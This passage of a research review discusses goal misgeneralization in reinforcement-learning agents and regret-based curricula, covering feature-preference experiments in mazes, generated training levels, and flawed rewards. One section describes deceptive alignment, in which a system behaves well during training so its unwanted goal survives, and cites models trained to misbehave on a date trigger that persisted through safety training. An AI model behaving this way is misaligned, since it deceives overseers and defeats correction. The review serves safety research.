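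A similar score worked well for Rutherford and colleagues in JaxNav. For the corner-seeking mouse, the score would be close to 1 in every maze with cheese elsewhere, even if the mouse had never found the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test this score, but doing so would show how much of the oracle's advantage comes from information about the best route and how much from information that a route exists.

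## 2026: How visual features and training order shape the goal an agent learns

Even an exact measure of regret can't distinguish two goals that earn the same reward on every available level. If every maze contains a red cross and no other object, an agent that looks for red things and an agent that looks for crosses both have zero regret. The goal an agent learns depends on the network, what the objects look like and what the agent learned before. Brown and Young (2026) studied these influences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training agents to reach one or two objects in turn and then letting them choose between others.

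### One goal, or two in sequence

The mazes have 8 by 8 squares, and the agent sees them as colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each other step gives a reward of -0.1. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps with PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 originals and 96 copies. For a second analysis, they added 190 agents trained with distractors, which are extra objects that bring no reward, for a total of 298.

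Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one new colour (green) and two new shapes, bringing the total to 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young call preferences coherent if each object can be given a single score so that the difference between two scores gives the odds of choosing one object over the other. For example, an agent that prefers a red cross to a blue ring by 3 to 1, and the blue ring to a black plus sign by 2 to 1, should prefer the red cross to the black plus sign by 6 to 1. Brown and Young fitted such scores, a version of the Elo ratings used in chess, to three-quarters of each agent's pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly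 predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

### What the agents valued

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as "red" by averaging the agent's scores over all the objects with that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black, so the colour doesn't help an agent find the goal.

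The pattern had exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, those trained on a feature only in the first stage valued it much more than comparable agents that never trained on it did.

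When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already collect the reward by looking for red objects, so it learned less about shape. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, but order made little difference when the goals had no feature in common.

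Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so any single example might be due to chance. The averages over many sequences are more reliable.

### Why earlier maze agents chose colour

These results seem to contradict Langosco and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated that preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze.

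They found that the two objects were not equally visible in the original test. The game shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the yellow gem in the simplified mazes, which have 5 by 5 squares and clearly visible shapes.

The image's three colour channels offer a better explanation. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on the green channel, it can see the yellow gem but has trouble seeing a red line. A green line looks exactly like the yellow training line in that channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only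 in the random seed.

The channels explain only part of the agents' choices. An agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. A red line on a black background is visible in only one channel, so by this reasoning agents trained on a red line should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, but they split about evenly.

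Several differences could explain why shape mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes. They used different shapes, and their results for crosses and diamonds show how much the choice of shape matters. A line may be a weak shape for these networks. Their red, green and blue objects also each used a single colour channel, so no colour was a mixture of two others, though it isn't clear that this would favour shape. The network, the background and the length of training differed as well. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't safe to conclude that agents generally prefer either colour or shape.

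### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, without simulating the maze or the network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It works as follows:

1. The model has ten latent values, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's two features. The matrix S lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.
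2. If an object is alone in a maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). The 1 stands for reaching nothing, which has a value of 0.
3. The model simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

   J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term grows as the agent reaches its goal more often. The second is the entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5. The entropy stops the goal's value from growing forever, and the adjustments end when v = 1/τ. A second stage starts from the latent values that the first stage produced. In a test with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1).

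The matrix, τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers in total, which Brown and Young fitted to the observed preferences using the same values for all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is about 1.4. The modelled agent then reaches a lone goal about 81% of the time.

A simplified version of the model shows how training order has its effects. Suppose the agent learns the values of all features equally fast, the features don't affect each other, and their values start at 0. Training on a red cross has to raise the object's value to 1.4, so "red" and "cross" get 0.7 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, "red" starts at 0.7, and the two features split only the remaining 0.7.

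| Training goals | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, "diamond" keeps its value, "red" gains more, and "cross" gains only half of what it would without the first stage. The agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although it trained on crosses last. In the fourth row, the goals share no feature, so reversing their order would change nothing.

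The model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which predicts the same kind of interference, called blocking. For example, a dog that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light that later accompanies the bell.

### How well the model predicts

The model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.03%. Part of the model's accuracy therefore came from predicting how often an agent reaches either object, and it is somewhat less accurate at predicting which object the agent prefers.

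They also measured the distance between predicted and observed probabilities, where lower is better. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. The best possible score for any model that adds up feature values was 0.125, obtained by fitting separate values to every agent's observed choices. The model therefore achieved about 89% of the possible improvement. It did almost as well (0.153) on training sequences left out of the fitting.

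Scoring every object separately for every agent, rather than adding up feature values, lowers the distance to 0.092, so agents must value some combinations of colour and shape at more or less than the sum of their parts.

Accounting for the order of training improves the model little. A version that trains on both goals at once had an accuracy of 87.10%, almost the same as the full model, while a version that considers only the last goal reached 77.28%. Knowing which goals an agent trained on is therefore much more useful than knowing their order. Order mattered somewhat more when Brown and Young fitted the models only to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage ones. The full model scored 0.185 on this test, and the version without order scored 0.202. They conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet represent its effects correctly.

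### Distractors as level design

Adding a distractor to a maze can turn it into a distinguishing level. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond, an agent that goes to any red object will sometimes go to the diamond first and lose 0.1 for every wasted step.

In the model, the distractor competes with the goal for the agent's choice. If features learn equally fast, each training step changes the latent values in proportion to

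(1 − p_goal) φ_goal − p_distractor φ_distractor.

At the start, the agent has an equal one-third chance of reaching the goal, the distractor or neither. "Cross" then rises by two units, "red" rises by one and "diamond" falls by one. Without the distractor, "cross" and "red" would rise equally, so the distractor shifts learning towards the feature that distinguishes the goal.

This would suit a designer who wants the agent to seek crosses of any colour. But if only red crosses count, the agent also needs to train on mazes with a blue cross as a distractor, because otherwise it can earn the full reward by seeking any cross.

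The evidence that real agents respond this way is indirect. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained with them. The predictions scored 0.154, about as good as the model's overall fit. But they didn't compare this with a version of the model that ignores distractors, so we can't tell how much of the success comes from modelling distractors.

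### What order could mean for a curriculum

A curriculum also presents levels in an order, and its levels usually share a goal, such as cheese that looks the same in every maze. Brown and Young found that order had strong effects precisely when goals shared a feature, so the timing of the levels that separate the true goal from the proxy might matter as well as their number.

The simplified model predicts that training order matters in mazes where the cheese usually lies on a dish. If the mouse first trains on mazes with cheese on a dish, "cheese" and "dish" get 0.7 each. Later mazes with cheese and no dish raise "cheese" to 1.4 but leave "dish" at 0.7. In the reverse order, "cheese" reaches 1.4 before the mouse sees a dish, so later training on mazes with dishes leaves "dish" at 0. When the mouse then has to choose between the two objects, the odds in favour of the cheese are 2 to 1 with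 the first order and 4 to 1 with the second. This suggests showing an agent the exceptions early, in this case the mazes without a dish, but no one has tested the prediction.

Early goals don't always persist. In Elliott and colleagues' grid world, agents kept missing out on reward by heading for the corner, so they later learned to go straight to the cheese. When the researchers put the cheese at a random spot in 60% or 70% of episodes and used a discount factor of 0.99, agents went directly from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. In Brown and Young's second-stage mazes, by contrast, blue diamonds appeared only as distractors, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value them. An early goal seems to persist when later levels don't penalize it, and a regret-based curriculum would then have no regret signal to correct it.

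Brown and Young fixed the goals and their order in advance, so their experiments don't test an adaptive curriculum. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tested four adaptive curricula, including PLR, in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, but they measured task success rather than which goal the agent had learned. In one of their games, the agent should push a box to a target when the box is yellow and leave it alone when it is blue. The box is blue three-quarters of the time. A hidden variable sets both the colour and the reward, which is 10 for a correct push and −10 for a wrong one.

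The curricula could also set the box's colour. Painting the box yellow doesn't change the hidden variable, so pushing a painted box earns 10 a quarter of the time and −10 otherwise, or −5 on average. The agents learned not to push yellow boxes. When Li and colleagues prevented the curricula from editing the colour, all four produced agents that did better than agents trained directly on the task. Agents can thus learn the wrong behaviour when an editor breaks the link between what they see and what earns reward, however well the curriculum chooses levels.

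Li and colleagues also constructed a small example in which training order causes harm. The agent has to make two decisions, and each of two training tasks teaches one of them correctly. But the second task rewards a different first decision, so it overwrites what the agent learned earlier, and the expected return on the full task falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Alternating between the tasks doesn't help. They solve this by making every later task preserve all the decisions that earlier tasks taught correctly.

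Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study is still the closest test of how adaptive curricula affect the goals agents learn. They compared complete training methods, which changed both how often and when agents met levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. To separate the two effects, a researcher could record every level that a curriculum selects and train a second agent on the same levels in shuffled order. If the second agent learned the proxy more often, the order itself would have made a difference.

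## 2025–2026: Whether the method's assumptions hold outside small mazes

In the small mazes, researchers could put the cheese anywhere and the reward was always correct. In other tasks, researchers may not be able to vary the levels so freely, the reward may sometimes be wrong, and deployment may involve situations that no available level contains. Any of these problems would undermine Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee.

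### Where new levels could come from

Moving the cheese in a maze program takes one line of code, but most real tasks have no program to edit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that levels could come from detailed simulators or from learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done so far.

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside such models. For each of seven Procgen games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, they recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels. One network learned to continue the recordings frame by frame, and another learned to predict rewards and the ends of episodes. An imagined episode starts from a recorded state and runs for a limited number of steps. The curriculum is a version of PLR that stores starting states and episode lengths instead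 of seeds.

The researchers then tested the agents on new levels of the real games. With the curriculum, agents averaged 6.20 in CoinRun and 5.41 in Maze, compared with 5.36 and 4.62 for agents that trained in the same world model on random starting states and lengths. In Heist, the curriculum agents averaged 2.91, about what Keshari's random policy earned. Each figure comes from three training runs.

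This method imagines new episodes in levels that were already recorded. If the cheese was in the corner in every recording, every imagined episode also starts with the cheese in the corner, and the curriculum can't choose a different start. A larger world model trained on many kinds of video might produce mazes that nobody recorded. Güzel and colleagues hope to use such models but didn't test any. Their replay score is also a variant of positive value loss, so it wouldn't detect a mouse that always walks to an empty corner.

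In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a large language model writes levels for the survival game Craftax as Python programs. The model receives a description of an earlier level and the agent's success rates, then writes a variation that can change the layout, the agent's equipment, the rules of combat and the achievement that completes the level. Agents trained this way reached a mean return of 48.6 in the ordinary game, against 41.6 for the best alternative. In 15% of episodes, they also beat the Gnome Warrior, an enemy that agents trained with the other methods never beat.

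A generator like this could vary features that engineers didn't think to make free parameters, perhaps including the one that separates a goal from its proxy. But the researchers ask the model for levels that suit the agent's current skills and choose which levels to replay by learnability, so they neglect the levels that most clearly expose a wrong goal.

The Craftax researchers found that their agents collected the game's small rewards for eating and gathering resources instead of working towards the goal of the generated level. They added a bonus for reaching that goal, worth at least twice the agent's latest average return in the ordinary game. This settled the conflict between the two rewards but didn't test whether an agent had learned a proxy from a correct reward.

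In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let the curriculum choose the task as well as the level. The agent receives each task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", as a small diagram of steps. When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because a task might require a red door in a level without doors. Robust PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with solvable pairs, while agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing. When the researchers drew tasks only from objects present in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomization did about as well as the curricula. The curricula's advantage therefore came mainly from filtering out unsolvable pairs.

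Varying the task could also weaken some proxies. If the target in the same room is the ball in one episode and the square in the next, an agent that always goes to the ball loses reward half the time. Varying the task wouldn't help with a proxy that accompanies the target in every task, such as a doorway that is always beside the red square.

None of these three studies measured which goal the agents had learned. They report returns and success rates on new levels, so they show that generators are becoming more flexible but not that the new levels fix wrongly learned goals.

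### Why the reward may be wrong on rare levels

Designers usually check a reward on the situations they expect. Mistakes on ordinary levels soon show up in the agent's behaviour, but one that affects a single level in a million may never do so. If the reward is a network trained on examples, it also has the least data about rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

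Levels imagined by a world model illustrate the problem. Suppose the coin is by the end wall in every CoinRun recording used for training. The network that predicts rewards may then learn to predict a reward at the wall, with or without a coin. Even if the world model could produce a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that ran past the coin to the wall would receive the full predicted reward and have zero measured regret, while an agent that stopped at the coin would have positive measured regret.

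Regret-based training can also amplify reward errors that would have little effect under random sampling. Suppose that in one of every million mazes, a fault gives the mouse a reward of 5 for touching a certain wall, while cheese gives 1 as usual. Learning to touch the wall would raise the average return under domain randomization by about 5 millionths, so the mouse would probably never learn it. But a mouse that fetches the cheese in the faulty maze has a measured regret of more than 3, and no ordinary maze can produce a regret above 1. An adversary that maximizes regret would therefore select the faulty maze until the mouse learned to touch the wall, by the same mechanism that finds rare mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

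Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results for AI systems that answer questions. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, rewards the answers it considers correct. The designer wants the system to report what it believes, but the system might instead learn to give answers the evaluator would approve of.

One example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere, a system that judges correctness and one that copies the engineer's judgments both earn full reward in training, and the method may produce either. If the engineer makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward copies the engineer's judgments, including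 the mistakes.

This is a problem for a curriculum that looks for hard cases. If the training set has no subtle bugs, the examples don't determine which of the two goals the system learns. Adding such rare cases helps only if someone can judge them correctly. The engineer misjudges the ones that best separate the two goals, so those examples may teach the system the wrong goal.

A reward can also leave out things that people care about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that human preferences are too complex to write down, so a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. They accept that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. If they are right about more capable agents, eliminating goal misgeneralization wouldn't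 be enough to prevent catastrophe, because minimax regret only makes an agent pursue the specified reward more reliably.

### When an agent can tell training from deployment

Friedl and colleagues also define when training leaves a goal undetermined. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every distribution used in training. This is slightly stricter than requiring every level to be non-distinguishing, because each goal's optimal policies must also be optimal for the other.

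They then consider a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous, and the second goal requires very bad behaviour somewhere outside the training distributions, the method may return an agent that competently pursues the second goal there. Like Theorem 1, this result shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

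Minimax-regret training fits this description when it works perfectly and the agent sees the whole level, because every policy with zero regret on the available levels is then an equally valid solution. The two results are compatible because Theorem 2's guarantee covers every level that the adversary could have chosen, while Friedl and colleagues' result describes what can happen on other levels.

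The set of levels available in training may be smaller than the designer thinks. Suppose a lamp is on in every training maze and off in every deployment maze. A mouse could fetch the cheese when the lamp is on and go to the corner when it is off. It would have no regret in training, even if the adversary had tried every possible position of the cheese. The deployment mazes are different levels to a mouse that can see the lamp, though the designer might believe they are the same as the training mazes.

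The designer can fix this by letting the adversary switch the lamp off. Outside a maze, however, many cues might work as the lamp does, such as the date, the image quality or the way users phrase their requests. The adversary would have to vary all of them or imitate deployment so closely that no difference remained.

A simple agent would probably not learn to depend on the lamp, since a rule that ignores it is simpler and earns the same reward. The danger is greater for an agent with a reason to behave differently in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that has a goal its developers don't want and plans far enough ahead to take its own training into account. If it acted on that goal during training, it would earn less reward and training would change the goal. It therefore has a reason to behave as the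 developers want until training ends, because its goal then survives and they are more likely to deploy it. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

Regret can't expose a system that behaves optimally on every level it recognizes as training. A more capable adversary would help only if it generated levels that the system mistook for deployment.

Ngo and colleagues give some evidence that language models can detect the relevant differences. For every news article in their test, GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly judged whether the article could have been in its pretraining data. They also cite Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived later safety training. The researchers created it deliberately, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist but not that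 it arises by itself. The maze experiments give no evidence either way, because the mice's rewards end with the episode and waiting gains them nothing.

### How much harm a wrong goal does

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount that in 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones, much as later researchers distinguished capability failure from goal misgeneralization. He did so in an essay on optimizing worst-case performance, which is also the aim of minimax regret.

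Ngo and colleagues explain why better generalization could make a malign failure worse. An agent might plan with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts their reward. Improving the first model prevents blunders, but if the second is biased towards the wrong outcome, the agent also reaches that outcome more reliably. Methods that normally improve generalization may therefore be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

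Regret isn't a good measure of this kind of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall far short of the best possible result and still do some good. They propose comparing its performance V with two other values. The baseline B is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value O is what to expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a city's building blocks scattered at random. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

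V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

In the grid-world example, B is about 7.8, O is 0, and no agent could earn more than 10. An agent that earns 7.8 may have a regret of up to 2.2, but it leaves people no worse off than before. One that earns 3.9 leaves them with half of what they had.

By this standard, the corner-seeking mouse does no harm. It earns 0 when it misses the cheese, the same score a designer would get by deploying no mouse. The failure is malign in Christiano's sense, but the only loss is a missed opportunity, and the same is true of an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun. The agent that followed the wrong bot to a large negative score is a better model of real damage. The maze experiments can therefore show how agents learn a wrong goal, but they provide little evidence about how bad the consequences would be elsewhere.

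A low enough regret would still rule out harm. In the grid world, if the best achievable value were 10, any agent with a regret below 2.2 would do better than the baseline. A high regret is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent either missed an opportunity or caused serious harm.

### Would stronger models make stronger adversaries?

In response to Ngo and colleagues' warning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for optimism because the adversary in a curriculum can also be a machine-learning system. Progress that makes agents more capable should also make adversaries better at finding or building rare, high-regret levels, so the correction would become stronger as the danger increases.

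Several results support this. In the maze experiments, ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust method and had the most flexible adversary. In *Dreaming in Code*, larger language models produced better curricula. The agents' mean return was 44.4 when a model with 30 billion parameters wrote the levels, 45.9 with 80 billion and 48.6 with 235 billion.

A language model can also suggest a proxy without any measure of regret. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 records of a mouse playing Procgen mazes with the cheese in the upper right and asked how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers had told it to look for this type of problem, but not what the proxy was. A search through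 random levels lacks this kind of insight, which a curriculum could use to decide what to vary.

But a strong adversary helps only if it has the right target. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL's flexibility made the results worse when its regret estimates were biased. In *Dreaming in Code*, the mean return fell to 41.1 when the largest model worked without the agent's results and the description of an earlier level. That is lower than with the smallest model, which had this information, and about the same as with no curriculum. Information about the agent's performance and a level to build on seem to have mattered more than model size.

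Greater capability also does not correct errors in the reward, and a stronger adversary would find more of them. The agent may become better at recognizing artificial levels as the adversary becomes better at making them, and nobody knows which would improve faster.

The argument is therefore convincing for the search for rare levels, provided that someone can measure regret. It is much weaker for wrong rewards and for agents that recognize when they are being trained. Researchers could test the claim about rare levels by giving language models of different sizes the same records of a corner-seeking mouse and counting how many of the mazes each model writes have the cheese outside the corner.

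### Help, feedback and competing hypotheses

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest starting from different assumptions, such as access to an expert, if every available level is non-distinguishing. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried using an expert in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly and could ask the expert to choose its next action.

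Asking an expert for help raised the agent's return, but when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it mostly asked too late, at the right-hand wall after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged an unusual observation worked about as well as asking at random. The expert takes over whenever the agent asks, so even pointless requests add some skilled play, and the higher return doesn't mean that the agent's own goal improved.

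To find out why the agent called the expert so late, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call it. The first controller, which received the screen as input, called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lie. The researchers conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. That claim goes further than the evidence from 2021, when Koch and Langosco found some features that responded to coins, though in a different network. If the conclusion is right, an agent trained only on ordinary levels may lack the information it needs to detect that something is wrong.

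Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4's diagnosis to change the reward instead. They paused training after 50 million steps and had the mouse play mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 chose the better attempt from each pair it was shown, and they trained a reward model on its choices. The mouse then trained for another 25 million steps on the original mazes with the new reward.

The results depended on how much the cheese's position varied in the original mazes. The researchers tried ten sizes for the upper-right region where the cheese could be. The feedback improved test reward at seven of them, with the largest gain at size 4, but made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. This is expected under Friedl and colleagues' definition of ambiguity, since even a perfect reward model can't separate the two goals on those mazes. For the feedback to help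 there, the mouse would have had to train on the new mazes as well.

The company Aligned AI took a third approach, called concept extrapolation, in which the agent forms several hypotheses about what its reward was for. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe in *CoinRun* how their agent learned to play levels with a moved coin without being given rewards on them. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 such levels. The company's algorithm searched for reward functions that fit the training data but gave different values for the new images. It produced two, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

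This agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A policy that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental. A cautious version that pursued both hypotheses, without a human choosing between them, reached 65.4%. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test.

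GPT-4's feedback and concept extrapolation reduce the need for rewards on distinguishing levels, but both still need the levels themselves. Asking for help doesn't require such levels during training, but it does require an expert who knows the right behaviour in deployment. A designer who can't generate distinguishing levels could use only this last method, and would need a better way to decide when to ask.

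### The people and papers that connect the two fields

Michael Dennis is the clearest link between research on curricula and research on goal misgeneralization. He led the work on PAIRED, helped to develop robust PLR and ACCEL, and, while at Google DeepMind, joined the 2025 study of goal misgeneralization by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. David Krueger, who also joined that study, had earlier co-written the goal misgeneralization paper by Langosco and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thank Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and ReMiDi co-author Samuel Coward for their help.

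The connection between unsupervised environment design and AI safety dates back to at least 2020, when Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, both known for their work on AI safety, co-authored the PAIRED paper. That paper presented minimax regret as a way to make agents robust and able to handle new environments. Until 2025, no one had tested whether it also keeps agents from learning a wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite both literatures in detail, from the forum posts by Hubinger and Barnett to the latest work on regret estimates. Two later papers, one by Güzel and colleagues and one by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, do not discuss goal misgeneralization in their main text, even though Dennis advised on the second. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues review the known weaknesses of regret, including irreducible regret and poor estimates, but only as obstacles to learning skills.

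On the safety side, Friedl et al. cite Langosco et al. and Shah et al. for the definition of goal misgeneralization but do not cite the 2025 study. These are only a few papers, and a full citation count might give a different picture. Still, the omission is notable because a regret-based curriculum is one way to look for levels that remove the ambiguity.
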